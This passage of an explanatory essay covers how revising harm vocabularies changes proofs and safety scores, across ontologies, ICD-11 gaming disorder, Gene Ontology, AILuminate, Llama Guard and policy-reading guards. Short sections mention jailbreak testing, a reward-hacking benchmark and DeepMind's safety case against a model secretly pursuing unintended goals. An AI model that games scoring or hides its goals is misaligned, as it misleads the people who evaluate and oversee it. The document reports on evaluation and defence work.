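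When an addition fails, Ghilardi and colleagues' method can produce a "witness", a description that something could have met before the addition but nothing can meet now. In one of their examples, a web service takes an integer and an array as inputs, and the developer adds a rule that it must also take a user ID, which is neither. The witness describes the service with only integers and arrays as inputs. The developer can then decide whether to rule out such a service. In the worst case, though, the shortest witness is far too long for anyone to read.

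The difficulty of the test depends on the description logic, the formal language in which developers write the ontology. Ghilardi and colleagues determined its difficulty for the logic ALC, and Lutz and Wolter did so for the simpler EL. *Conservative Extensions in Expressive Description Logics* (Lutz, Walther and Wolter, 2007) covers two richer logics.

| Logic | What it can express | Difficulty of the test |
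|---|---|---|
| EL | "And", "has some" | ExpTime-complete |
| ALC | Also "not" | 2ExpTime-complete |
| ALCQI | Also counting and reversed relations | 2ExpTime-complete |
| ALCQIO | Also particular named individuals | Undecidable |

The worst-case running time grows roughly like 2ⁿ for an ExpTime-complete problem and like 2 to the power 2ⁿ for a 2ExpTime-complete problem, where n is the size of the input. When n is 5, these values are 32 and about 4 billion. A problem is "undecidable" if no algorithm can give the right answer in every case. OWL 2 includes all the features of ALCQIO, so developers should not expect a tool that can verify every compatibility label.

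These results are less discouraging for small revisions. In ALC, the running time is singly exponential in the size of the original ontology and doubly exponential only in the size of the additions, which are usually much smaller. SNOMED CT uses EL or something close to it.

Whether an addition is conservative can also depend on the choice of logic. Lutz and Wolter consider an addition that implies that a human who eats only plants eats something vegetarian. The addition is conservative when tested on conclusions in EL, because EL cannot express "only", but not when tested on conclusions in ALC.

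### Open and closed definitions of harm

The following example is the author's own. It compares two ways to define harm, using an act that frightens someone without touching them.

| | Open definition | Closed definition |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Every physical harm is a harm | Harm is physical harm and nothing else |
| An act is not a physical harm | It may still be a harm | It is provably harmless |
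| Designers add psychological harm as a kind of harm | Conservative | Conservative |
| Someone records an act as psychologically but not physically harmful | No contradiction | Contradiction |

The open definition lets designers freely add psychological harm, and later financial harm. But showing that an act causes no physical harm never proves it harmless, because the definition leaves room for other kinds of harm. A guardian AI that had to prove acts harmless before allowing them could not approve any act on this evidence.

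A closed definition, under which every harm is physical, makes it possible to prove that an act is harmless. But it leads to a contradiction if someone records a frightening act as a psychological harm and not a physical one. A psychological harm is a harm, so under the definition the act must also be a physical harm. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so a guardian reasoning from these records could prove any act harmless.

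The test for conservative extensions does not detect this. When the designers add psychological harm to the closed definition, the new rule implies that every psychological harm is also physical, but the test does not check that conclusion because it contains a new term. The addition would pass even if the designers also stated that no psychological harm is physical, which would mean the new category could never contain anything. Ordinary reasoning software can detect an empty category, but the designers would have to run that check separately.

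To remove the contradiction, the editors have to replace the definition, for example with "harm is physical or psychological harm, and nothing else". The new version no longer contains the old definition, so it isn't an extension of the old version. This is common when editors revise an ontology, and *Inseparability and Conservative Extensions of Description Logic Ontologies* (2018) therefore recommends a broader comparison for versioning. Two versions are inseparable for a chosen set of terms if they imply the same things about those terms. The two versions here are not inseparable for "harm" and "physical harm", since only the old one implies that every harm is physical, and the revision was meant to remove that implication.

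When designers add psychological harm to a definition of harm, they can reuse the old proof and need a new one only for the addition. They could follow SNOMED CT's practice and give the revised concept its own number. The old proof would then still hold for the old concept, and a reader who checked the number would not mistake that proof for a guarantee under the new one.

The description logic EL has no negation, so an ontology written in it can't express that an act is harmless. A new definition of harm therefore can't contradict an earlier statement that an act is harmless. SNOMED CT's editors can add diseases more freely because the ontology doesn't need to support proofs that a patient is well.

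### Gaming disorder in ICD-11

An addition to a vocabulary may pass every logical test and still be a bad idea. The World Health Organization (WHO) faced this objection when it added gaming disorder to ICD-11, the eleventh edition of its International Classification of Diseases. *Gaming disorder in the ICD-11* (Musetti, Floros and colleagues, 2025) traces the decision to annual expert meetings that began in 2014 and eventually involved 66 experts from 25 countries. The WHO put the disorder in a draft of ICD-11 in 2015.

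On 9 November 2016, 26 scholars asked the WHO's advisory group on mental health to take gaming disorder out of ICD-11. They published the letter as *Scholars’ open debate paper on the World Health Organization ICD-11 Gaming Disorder* (Aarseth, Bean and colleagues, 2017). Their first complaint was that few studies involved patients, and those that did were small. They also thought that the criteria borrowed too much from those for drug use and gambling. Someone who thinks about games a lot, or plays to cheer themselves up, might appear to have symptoms while living a normal life. Heavy gaming might also be a way of coping with some other problem, which doctors would then fail to treat.

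Other objections concerned the category's likely effects. Aarseth and colleagues expected researchers to design screening tests for the disorder instead of asking whether it was real. They feared the diagnosis would stigmatize millions of healthy children, and pointed out that adults in some parts of the world already forced children into military-style camps for "gaming addiction".

In reply, Billieux, King and colleagues (2017), in *Functional impairment matters in the screening and diagnosis of gaming disorder*, emphasised impairment, meaning damage to a person's ability to function in daily life. Rumpf, Achab and colleagues, in *Including gaming disorder in the ICD-11*, answered a later paper by critics of the proposal, arguing that the critics overlooked clinical and public health needs and that the gaming industry could use media scholars' arguments to escape responsibility. The point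 about industry doesn't answer the complaint about weak evidence, and Aarseth and colleagues had declared no industry funding.

The World Health Assembly, where the WHO's member states make its major decisions, recognised gaming disorder on 25 May 2019. An American industry body, the Entertainment Software Association, urged the WHO to reverse course. *Sharpening the focus on gaming disorder* describes the preceding process as a four-year consultation. Critics could therefore submit objections and received published replies, but governments made the decision.

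The final definition requires loss of control over gaming, priority for gaming over other activities, and continued play despite negative consequences, generally for at least 12 months. Frequent play alone isn't enough. It leaves out playing to escape and lying about gaming, which addresses part of the complaint about borrowed symptoms. But Musetti and colleagues cite a review that found the criteria essentially identical to those for gambling disorder.

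Later research has not settled the argument. In one study that Musetti and colleagues describe, 60.4 per cent of participants with a diagnosis had a different one a year later, though many of them had milder cases. Another study, of 3,034 adolescents in Singapore, concluded that other mental disorders explained the symptoms better. But brain studies have found similarities with gambling and substance use disorders.

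Old medical records remain readable after such an addition, but counts based on them can mislead. A boy with severe gaming problems in 2010 could not have received an ICD diagnosis of gaming disorder because the category didn't exist, so the absence of such diagnoses doesn't show that nobody had the problem. *Overview of systematic reviews and meta-analyses on problematic video game use* found that differing definitions also make research harder to combine.

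### Old gene data under new versions

Geneticists can directly measure the effect of revising a vocabulary by analysing the same data with each version. The Gene Ontology is a vocabulary for what genes do, and its annotations link particular genes to its terms. When researchers find that a disease changes the activity of certain genes, they use the terms and annotations to work out what those genes have in common.

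Enrichment analysis tests whether an annotation appears in a list of genes more often than chance would produce. If 100 of 20,000 genes have the annotation "immune response", a random list of 200 genes would contain about one of them. If a list of 200 genes associated with a disease contains ten, researchers have reason to think that the disease involves the immune system.

Tomczak, Mortensen and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretation of biological experiments changes with evolution of the Gene Ontology*, applied this method to gene lists from 104 disease analyses, based on more than 23,000 human samples. They kept the lists fixed and repeated the analysis with every combination of yearly versions of the ontology and the annotations from 2004 to 2015. Over that period, the number of terms grew from 16,139 to 40,810, and the number of annotations of human genes from 19,616 to 109,162. They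 compared each result with the one from March 2015 using the Jaccard index:

J = (number of terms in both results) / (number of terms in either result).

A J of 1 means the results are identical, and 0 means they have nothing in common. For influenza, the analysis produced four significant terms with the 2004 versions and 112 with the 2015 versions. Even if all four were among the 112, J could be no higher than 4/112, or about 0.04.

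Tomczak and colleagues also varied the ontology and the annotations separately. With the annotations fixed at January 2015, the median J rose from 0.27 for the 2004 ontology to 1 for the 2015 one. With the ontology fixed instead, the median stayed between 0.038 and 0.1 until 2010 and then rose steadily. New information about which genes belong under a term therefore seems to have affected the results more than changes to the terms and their relations. Similarly, if staff changed how they filed incidents under a harm vocabulary, results based on it might change even though the written definitions stayed the same.

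The influenza data show how the two kinds of change combine. Scientists had known since 1981 that the body responds to influenza by producing a protein called interferon-gamma, but the term "response to interferon-gamma" entered the ontology only in March 2008. Until 2011, 15 genes had that annotation, and only two of them were among the 967 on the influenza list. By 2012 the number of annotated genes had grown to 87, and the term became significant. A researcher who ran the analysis in 2010 would have missed the response even though it was present in the data.

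According to *A review on Gene Ontology evaluations*, an earlier study by Groß and colleagues found the results surprisingly stable, as long as similar terms counted as matches. Tomczak and colleagues point out that this study used only two datasets and compared versions at most four years apart. It also measured overlap differently, with the Dice index, which is twice the number of shared terms divided by the sum of the two results' term counts. If two results each contain 100 terms and share 50, the Dice index is 0.5 but the Jaccard index is only 0.33.

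Tomczak and colleagues acknowledge that their measure, the Jaccard index, ignores similarity between terms. If an old analysis finds "immune response" and a new one finds "innate immune response", the index treats them as unrelated, though a biologist would see little difference. Their figures therefore probably exaggerate how much a biologist's interpretation would change. Similar terms can't explain the influenza result, however, since none of the four significant terms from 2004 concerned immunity.

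They recommend that researchers publish the exact versions they used along with the full gene list, and repeat the analysis from time to time. A laboratory that kept only the names of the significant terms could not repeat the analysis, because those names don't show which other genes were on the list.

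## Hazard categories in language model safety tests

Safety scores for language models, like the results of the gene analyses, can change when somebody revises the vocabulary they are based on. Developers calculate these scores with a benchmark, a standard set of test prompts with rules for judging the replies. The benchmark's maintainers sometimes revise its list of harms. In 2024, MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, revised its list from 13 categories in the April trial version to 12 in the full version, called AILuminate, in December.

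### The trial version

Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) explain in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* how they chose the benchmark's 13 categories, which they call "hazards", meaning possible sources of harm. A reply with instructions for making nerve gas is a hazard even if the person who asked never makes any.

A small group of the authors wrote most of the list in ten weeks, with comments from the working group at its weekly meetings. They reviewed more than 25 existing taxonomies and interviewed 12 civil society experts from outside the group. They prioritised activities that countries widely recognise as illegal and replies that pose a heightened risk to society or individuals.

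The trial version had 43,090 prompts, which covered only seven of the 13 categories. Vidgen and colleagues warned that nobody should use it to assess a model's safety, and they withheld the names of the models they tested. They released it to show their method and to get comments.

| Category | Trial version (v0.5) | AILuminate v1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, suicide and self-harm, hate | Tested | Tested |
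| Privacy, intellectual property, defamation, sexual content | Listed but not tested | Tested |
| Specialised advice | Listed but not tested | Tested, and now includes elections |
| Elections | Listed but not tested | Merged into specialised advice |
| Bias | Not listed | Not listed |

### What changed in AILuminate

The merger shortened the list and also changed how election misinformation is treated. Vidgen and colleagues had given it as an example of a heightened risk to society. In *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), annotators check whether a reply about voting contains advice and whether it has a disclaimer, but not whether it is true. Suppose a chatbot tells a voter that the polls close at 10 p.m. The reply is acceptable if they close at 8 but the chatbot advises her to verify the time, and it is a violation if they do close at 10 but the chatbot gives no disclaimer.

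Other categories kept their names, but their contents changed. The trial version listed non-sexual child abuse under non-violent crimes, although a note placed physical abuse under violent crimes. AILuminate lists child abuse under violent crimes, and its examples of non-violent crimes now include hacking and psychological abuse. It also dropped prostitution and indecent exposure from its examples of sex-related crimes. Neither version describes its examples as complete, so two annotators could disagree about whether dropping these two has any effect.

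Ghosh and colleagues left out bias, which is difficult to fit into the test. AILuminate judges one reply at a time, but a single reply rarely shows that a model treats women and men differently. A separate MLCommons project is trying out pairs of prompts that differ only in gender, such as one about a girl who does ballet and one about a boy who does. Software then compares how positive the two replies are. AILuminate's scoring formula can't include this comparison because it counts violating replies. The lunch trolley's designers had the same difficulty when their world model contained no variable for privacy.

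Anyone could join the working group that wrote the AILuminate categories, but most members were researchers and engineers. insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024) also mentions civil society representatives, alongside technical experts from Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies. The group chose the hazards by consensus. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the group held no public comment period and wrote the standard in line with US cultural norms. They also list a more transparent way of handling feedback among the improvements still to make.

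In a side project, the Indian organisation Tattle Civic Tech wrote Hindi prompts about hate and sex-related crimes with social workers, psychologists and journalists who had direct knowledge of those harms. Their input shaped the prompts but did not change the hazard categories.

### How a longer list changes the score

AILuminate's basic score is the percentage of replies that violate the standard:

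S = violating replies / all replies × 100%.

Suppose a benchmark has seven categories of 100 prompts each, and a model's replies violate the standard 2 per cent of the time in every category. The model has 14 violations in 700 replies, so its score is 2 per cent. The maintainers then add five categories of 100 prompts each, in which the same model has a violation rate of 10 per cent. Its new score is

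(14 + 50) / (700 + 500) = 64 / 1,200 = 5.3%.

The model hasn't changed, but its score is more than two and a half times as high.

Adding categories can also lower the score. If the model had no violations in the five new categories, it would have 14 violations in 1,200 replies, or 1.2 per cent. The score can fall because it is an average over prompts, and new categories add prompts. In a world model, widening the definition of harm cannot lower the probability of harm.

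Even merging one category into another can change a model's score. Suppose a benchmark has 13 equal-sized categories, and a model has a violation rate of 20 per cent for elections and 2 per cent for each of the others. Its score is 3.4 per cent. The maintainers then make elections one of four equal parts of the specialised advice category and give each of the 12 remaining categories the same number of prompts. The score falls to 2.4 per cent because election prompts now make up about 2 per cent of the test instead of 8.

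AILuminate's grades compensate for some of these effects. MLCommons divides a model's score by that of a reference system:

S* = S(model) / S(reference).

It takes the two best-scoring models with fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters, and uses the worse of their two scores as the reference. A ratio of up to 0.5 is rated "Very Good", one between 0.5 and 1.5 "Good", one from 1.5 up to 3 "Fair", and anything higher "Poor".

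If the reference also has violation rates of 2 per cent in the old categories and 10 per cent in the new ones, the ratio is 1 before and after the expansion, and the model stays at "Good". If the reference's rate in the new categories is 4 per cent, its overall violation rate is 34 in 1,200, or 2.8 per cent, so the ratio rises to 1.9 and the model drops to "Fair". The grade therefore corrects for new categories that are hard for every model, but not for those where this model is unusually weak.

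The reference changes over time. If a better small model lowers the reference score from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, a model that still scores 2 per cent falls from "Good" to "Fair", even if the hazard categories have not changed. Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference to improve and want this to raise the standard. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* explains that "Good" means a risk no higher than that of accessible models available today, so the same grade may describe different levels of safety in different years.

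The grade "Excellent" requires a violation rate of no more than 0.1 per cent, regardless of the reference. The official test has 12,000 prompts, so this allows 12 violations. A model with ten would qualify. If MLCommons added a category of 1,000 prompts and the model had five violations there, its rate would be 15 in 13,000, or 0.115 per cent, and it would lose the grade.

### Keeping a trend readable

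Suppose a company tested model A last year on the seven original categories and published a score of 2 per cent. This year it tests model B on all 12 and publishes 4.3 per cent, so its models seem to have become much less safe. The full figures would be more useful:

| | Original seven categories | Five new categories | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 10% | 5.3% |
| Model B | 3% | 6% | 4.3% |

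When model A is rerun on the new version, model B has the better overall score, but the category scores show that model B is worse on the original harms. A frozen subset, which is a set of old prompts that the maintainers keep unchanged, would also show this, even if they rewrote the other prompts in those seven categories.

Each remedy has practical limits. A company may have withdrawn model A, which would make a rerun impossible. Frozen prompts may end up in training data, so that a model learns the right answers without becoming safer. Vidgen and colleagues published all of the trial version's prompts and recognised this danger. For AILuminate, MLCommons keeps the official prompts secret and has reserve prompts to replace some of them. Replacing prompts helps prevent models from learning the test, but it also gradually removes the fixed set needed to measure a trend.

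Reporting by category works best when the maintainers only add categories. When they move content between categories, as may have happened with child abuse, results for those categories are no longer comparable over time, but the total can stay the same, so it gives the better comparison.

AILuminate's annotators also judge every reply against all 12 categories, whichever category the prompt belongs to. Suppose someone asks how to hide cash income from the tax office, a prompt about non-violent crime. The model refuses but gives detailed legal advice on what to declare, without a disclaimer. This reply is acceptable until the maintainers add specialised advice to the list, after which the scoring system counts it as a violation under non-violent crime. If this happens with seven of the 700 old prompts, the score on them rises from 2 per cent to 3 per cent, although the model, the prompts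 and the replies are the same. A frozen subset of prompts therefore also needs frozen rules for judging the replies.

Researchers can measure this effect using saved replies. MLCommons' software stores the data from each run, so annotators could judge last year's replies by this year's rules without access to the old model. Tomczak and colleagues did much the same with their gene lists. The method works for a revised definition, but a new category usually needs prompts that nobody put to the old model.

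MLCommons restricts the use of old versions but doesn't provide a method for converting their scores. Companies that publish results must give the version number and declare that results from a retired version are "obsolete and should not be used for safety assessment or decision-making." They may use a retired version for new tests only in internal development, or in scientific papers that also report results from the newest version. The rule stops a company from advertising a flattering score from an easier test. The exception for scientific papers could help with comparisons, because a researcher who runs the same models on both versions can see how much the change of version affects the scores.

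Vidgen and colleagues named tracking changes in AI safety over time as one of the group's long-term goals. MLCommons has made it hard for outsiders to do that across the 2024 revision. They can't match a model's AILuminate grade with its trial score, because the trial models are anonymous. They also can't repeat the official test, because MLCommons keeps its prompts and evaluator secret. However, MLCommons had a good reason to abandon the trial version. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) reports that the trial's creators found flaws that could give people a false sense of safety, and that more than 100 researchers and engineers then worked on fixing them. Keeping part of the old test to preserve the trend would have kept some of those flaws.

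### Extensions that leave the list alone

Since December 2024, MLCommons has extended the benchmark without changing the number of categories. It added French in February 2025, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025). In May, MLCommons (2025) announced trial scores in Chinese and grades for more models, and the benchmark still had 12 categories.

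According to MLCommons, a draft jailbreak benchmark, which tests models against deliberate attempts to get around their safeguards, keeps AILuminate's categories and grading rules, so the effect of the attacks can be measured. If a model has a violation rate of 2 per cent with ordinary prompts and 9 per cent under attack, the attacks have added seven percentage points. If the jailbreak test also included new categories, nobody could tell how much of the increase came from the attacks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026 Chapter 3 Responsible AI* (2026) reports that several frontier models earned "Good" or "Very Good" on the ordinary test and that every model tested did worse under attack.

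New hazards can also have their own tests. Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company, announced a tracker with 17 benchmarks. One measures reward hacking, in which a system exploits a weakness in how people score its work instead of doing the task. AILuminate has no category for reward hacking. Because the tracker reports a separate rate for it, the company can track it over time without disrupting existing trends, but a buyer who wants a single grade still has to decide how to weigh 17 results.

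### Llama Guard's changing lists

Meta's Llama Guard models are classifiers that label a prompt or reply safe or unsafe and, if it is unsafe, name the category. MLCommons considered Llama Guard when it chose models for its evaluator, and Meta adopted MLCommons' categories.

| Release | Categories | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (December 2023) | 6 | Violence and hate; sexual content; guns and illegal weapons; controlled substances; suicide and self-harm; criminal planning |
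| Llama Guard 2 (April 2024) | 11 | MLCommons' 13 trial categories without elections and defamation |
| Llama Guard 3 (July 2024) | 14 | All 13 trial categories, plus abuse of code interpreters |
| Llama Guard 4 (April 2025) | 14 | The same 14 |

Meta left elections and defamation out of Llama Guard 2 because a classifier needs current facts to judge whether a claim about a candidate or a private person is true. Meta later added both categories. MLCommons merged its elections category into specialised advice, but Llama Guard 4 still listed elections separately four months later, so the two lists no longer matched.

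The codes also changed meaning. S5 stood for specialised advice in Llama Guard 2 but stands for defamation in Llama Guard 3. A company that logged only the codes could mistake an old record of unqualified medical advice for one of defamation. SNOMED CT's editors avoid this by never giving an old number to a new concept.

Adding a hazard category creates more labelling work because a classifier learns from labelled examples. MLCommons hired two companies to label replies, then used the labels to train AILuminate's evaluator. Three people judged each reply, and the majority decided whether it was a violation. If MLCommons added a category, some replies that the raters had correctly labelled acceptable would become violations. An evaluator trained on the old labels would learn to accept those replies, so people would have to review the old examples as well as label new ones.

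When a hazard category is added, the test data need new labels too, which makes accuracy figures hard to compare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 test replies are violations, and a classifier catches 90 of them. Its maintainers then add defamation to the list, and raters find 40 more violations in the same replies. The classifier has never learned to recognise defamation and catches none of these, so the share of violations it catches falls from 90% to about 64%.

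| | Original 100 violations | 40 new violations | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old classifier, old list | 90 | Not counted | 90% |
| Old classifier, new list | 90 | 0 | 64% |
| Retrained classifier, new list | 86 | 40 | 90% |

The retrained classifier appears to restore the original accuracy, but it misses four more of the original violations than the old one did. The drop to 64 per cent is equally misleading if readers conclude that the old classifier has got worse. Meta reported a similar drop in its model card for Llama Guard 2. The first Llama Guard did worse on the new test data, and Meta attributed this to the expansion from six categories to 11, which it had not trained the older model to handle.

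Users can also give Llama Guard a different category list in the prompt, but accuracy figures for Meta's list don't automatically apply to theirs.

### Stable headings and changing contents

Some designers of harm taxonomies hope to limit the disruption from revisions by using several levels. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) sorts 69 subcategories under nine broad headings. More than 25 volunteers answered an open call to work on the taxonomy, which drew on over 1,500 incidents and issues in a public database. They classified the same incidents separately, compared the cases where they disagreed, and adjusted the taxonomy week by week. One aim was to make the taxonomy easy to extend as technology changed.

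*In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) is more explicit about where change should happen. Its taxonomy has two domains, 11 categories and 66 types of harm. Khan and Prithula intend the domains and categories to remain stable while the lower levels grow. For example, the code H.H2.01 stands for mental health harm, which belongs to psychological and cognitive harm (H.H2). Editors can add types or extend the codes down to a single incident.

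This works well for filing. A researcher who collected every incident under H.H2 last year can collect the new types this year with the same search. It doesn't protect a score. Suppose a benchmark has 100 prompts for each of the three existing types under H.H2, and a model has a violation rate of 2 per cent, or six violations in 300 replies. Editors add a fourth type, emotional dependence on chatbots, with 100 prompts and 22 violations. The score for psychological and cognitive harm is now

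(6 + 22) / 400 = 7%,

although the heading is the same. The stable heading may even mislead readers, who have no obvious reason to suspect that its contents have changed.

The result is different if editors only divide existing categories. They could split mental health harm into anxiety and depression and share the same 100 prompts between them. The category would still have six violations in 300 replies. A proved bound on the probability of psychological harm would also still hold after the split, but it might not hold if editors added emotional dependence. A layered taxonomy would therefore protect scores and proofs only if its rules allowed editors to divide a category but not to enlarge it. Khan and Prithula don't impose that limit, and imposing it would defeat much of the purpose of an extensible list, because an unforeseen harm might not fit under any existing heading.

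Scores can also change without any edit to the taxonomy. For AILuminate's suicide and self-harm category, psychiatric specialists from Stanford developed a method that accounts for how strongly a prompt suggests suicidal thoughts. They can recognise dangerous replies that ordinary annotators may miss. MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* says a future release will include their work. If the specialists find more violations, models' scores in the category will rise, even though the category's name and place in the list stay the same.

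Khan and Prithula's upper levels may also be unstable. They designed the categories to be mutually exclusive, but fraud appears both under economic and corporate harm and under financial harm to individuals. Suppose a criminal clones an executive's voice and persuades a clerk to transfer the firm's money, and the clerk loses her job. One person might file the incident under harm to the firm and another under harm to the clerk. A later rule assigning such cases to one category would change the totals for both without changing either heading.

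To support their categories, Khan and Prithula rated how strongly each of 11 ethical theories condemns each category of harm, and found statistically significant support for all 11 categories. However, they compared the average rating with zero, and the lowest rating they gave was 1 on a scale up to 3, so a category could hardly have failed the test. The ratings may show that many ethical theories condemn these harms, but they provide little evidence that the boundaries between the categories will last.

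### A threshold left to society

These taxonomies sort harms by kind, but a safety claim may also depend on how severe a harm must be to count. In a published safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers had not intended. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found that the safety case didn't define "severe harm".

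In another paper, DeepMind described severe harm as incidents serious enough to significantly harm humanity. It argued that society, not DeepMind, should decide which harms are severe. This is reasonable because a company that sets its own threshold can choose one that its product meets. But society has not agreed on a threshold, and the reviewers argued that until it does, DeepMind has to state what scale of harm its argument covers. They thought it was impossible to review a safety claim without fully defining what it was about.

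They therefore adopted their own definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. Even this definition was hard to apply consistently. One of their examples of severe harm is a faulty software update in 2012 that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million, less than half their financial threshold.

DeepMind could have stated a provisional threshold and invited others to challenge it, but the number it chose would still have affected how long the argument remained useful. If DeepMind showed that a model could not cause 100 deaths and society later set the threshold at ten, the argument would not rule out the model causing 50. An argument based on a threshold of ten would also cover a later threshold of 100, but it would have needed stronger evidence from the start.

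## Guards that take a written policy as input

A provisional definition of severe harm is easier to revise if the guard that enforces it is easy to change. Adding a category to a classifier such as Llama Guard usually means retraining it, but some newer guards take the definition as a written policy that the operator can replace at any time. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is a language model that reads the policy each time it classifies a case. Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks translate the policy into logic in advance, then decide each case with a solver, a program that works out what follows from a set of formulas.

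Suppose the care home gives residents' relatives a chatbot with the rule "Do not give advice likely to cause serious distress". A daughter asks what to tell her father, who has dementia and keeps asking where his late wife is. The chatbot drafts a reply advising her to tell him the truth each time, so every evening he may learn of his wife's death as if for the first time. The home defines serious distress as distress that needs treatment. After complaints from relatives, it widens the definition to include distress that disturbs someone's sleep for at least seven nights.

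### A model that reads the policy each time

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in two sizes that anyone can download and run. According to OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, the operator puts the policy in the system message, which holds standing instructions, and the text to judge in the user message. The model writes its reasoning in one channel and its decision in another, in whatever format the policy specifies, such as 1 for a violation and 0 for none. OpenAI recommends that a policy have four parts: instructions, definitions of key terms, criteria for what is and isn't allowed, and short examples of borderline cases.

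Under the home's first definition, the model might return 0 on the grounds that the father will be upset but is unlikely to need treatment. The home then adds the words about sleep and submits the same draft again. The model might now return 1 on the grounds that fresh grief every evening would keep him awake for weeks. The edit takes effect with the next request, and the model doesn't need to be retrained.

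But there is no proof that the model will interpret the words this way. It has to decide what probability counts as "likely", whether the seven nights must be consecutive, and how a man described in only two sentences will react to the news. OpenAI advises policy writers to avoid words such as "generally" and "usually", and to send ambiguous cases to human reviewers. In Dalrymple and colleagues' ranking of specifications, this guard is at level 2, where a black-box AI interprets ordinary language.

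The home's revision only widens the definition, so any advice that broke the old rule also breaks the new one. But the model could still flag a reply under the old definition and allow it under the new one, for example because its reasoning now focuses on sleep and misses the need for treatment. The home can look for such reversals by running the model with both definitions on saved conversations, though this wouldn't rule out reversals in other conversations. OpenAI recommends testing a revised policy before using it.

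The written reasoning may help a relative who wants to challenge a decision. But OpenAI warns in *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) that it can contain invented content, including wording that doesn't reflect the policy the operator supplied. The relative might then dispute a rule that the home never wrote.

### Accuracy, wording and cost

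OpenAI tested the models on its own moderation policies, several at a time. It counted a result as accurate only if the model labelled the text correctly under every policy. It also reported F1 scores on two public datasets. A guard's F1 score is high only if it finds most violations and raises few false alarms. For example, a guard that flags 80 posts correctly, flags 20 wrongly and misses 20 violations has an F1 score of 80 per cent.

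| Model | Correct under every policy | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation data | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| OpenAI's internal version | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the extra training | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

The low scores in the first column can reflect high accuracy on each policy. If a model is right 93 per cent of the time under each of ten policies, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all ten right only 48 per cent of the time (0.93¹⁰). OpenAI didn't publish the number of policies, so readers can't calculate the accuracy for a single policy. For the 2022 data, OpenAI adapted one of its policies to account for changes since then, presumably to match the older labels.

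Adding policies to the prompt causes small but meaningful losses of accuracy, according to OpenAI. If the care home adds a policy on privacy, the guard may become less accurate about distress, even though the definition of distress hasn't changed. The model can handle a policy of about 10,000 tokens (word fragments), but in early tests it worked best with 400 to 600, or roughly 300 to 450 English words. A home that added a clause after every complaint would soon exceed that.

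In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) trained guards for a wider range of rules, using ordinary safety data and 40,000 artificial policies with rules such as a ban on offering discounts. They tested the guards on 543 conversations with rules that were not in the training data. The best version had an F1 score of 73.1 per cent, against 70.1 for the general-purpose model GPT-4o-mini and 13.1 for Llama Guard 3. Llama Guard 3 had averaged 72.1 per cent on six conventional safety tests, so its low score mainly reflects the unfamiliar rules.

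Hoover and colleagues filtered out ambiguous rules while making their data. When several people labelled 25 of the test conversations, they agreed on every one. The filter might well have removed a rule about "serious distress". The 73.1 per cent score therefore measures how well the guard applies a clear rule, and is little evidence of how it would interpret a disputed one.

A guard can also score well without relying much on the policy if the conversations that break the rules tend to look harmful anyway. To test for this, *LPG* (2026) took 30 per cent of the conversations originally labelled unsafe, deleted all the rules each one broke, and changed the correct label to safe. A guard that reacts to the content instead of following the policy will still flag these conversations. *LPG* interprets the gap between DynaGuard's results on the original and altered data as a sign of how much its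 accuracy depended on the wording and order of the rules.

*SingGuard* (2026) likewise warns that putting a new policy in the prompt may not change a model's judgement. Its developers trained a guard on the same content under different policies, relabelling it for each one. In the care home's case, the training data would include the daughter's conversation twice, labelled safe under the narrow definition and unsafe under the wide one. This should make the guard more responsive to policy edits, but tests are needed to show how responsive it is.

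Reading a policy afresh for every case takes a lot of computing. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that safety reasoning took up to 16 per cent of OpenAI's total computing in some recent launches. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard. Its launch post, *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, recommends the model for subtle subjects and for risks with too few examples to train a classifier, where speed matters less.

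OpenAI saves compute in its internal version by using smaller, faster classifiers to choose which content the policy-reading model judges. An edit to the policy therefore affects only the content those classifiers pass on. If the care home's first classifier passes on only conversations about medical emergencies, the daughter's question never reaches the model that reads the policy. Widening the definition of distress won't change how her question is handled until somebody changes the classifier.

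### Turning the policy into logic

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells Automated Reasoning checks as part of its cloud service. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* explains that a policy consists of variables, types and rules. Each variable has a name, a description in ordinary language and a type, which may be true or false, a whole number, a decimal, or one item from a list that the operator defines, such as kinds of leave. The rules connect the variables, usually in the form "if this, then that". Language models draft the policy from a document such as a staff handbook, and people can correct it.

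In one of AWS's examples, a rule entitles full-time employees to parental leave after more than 12 months. An employee mentions that she works full-time and has been there for 18 months, and a chatbot tells her that she is eligible. Language models translate the conversation into

isFullTime = true, tenureMonths = 18, eligibleForParentalLeave = true.

The solver confirms that the last statement follows from the first two and the rule, and returns the verdict "valid".

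The care home would need two rules:

if seriousDistressLikely, then not adviceAllowed;
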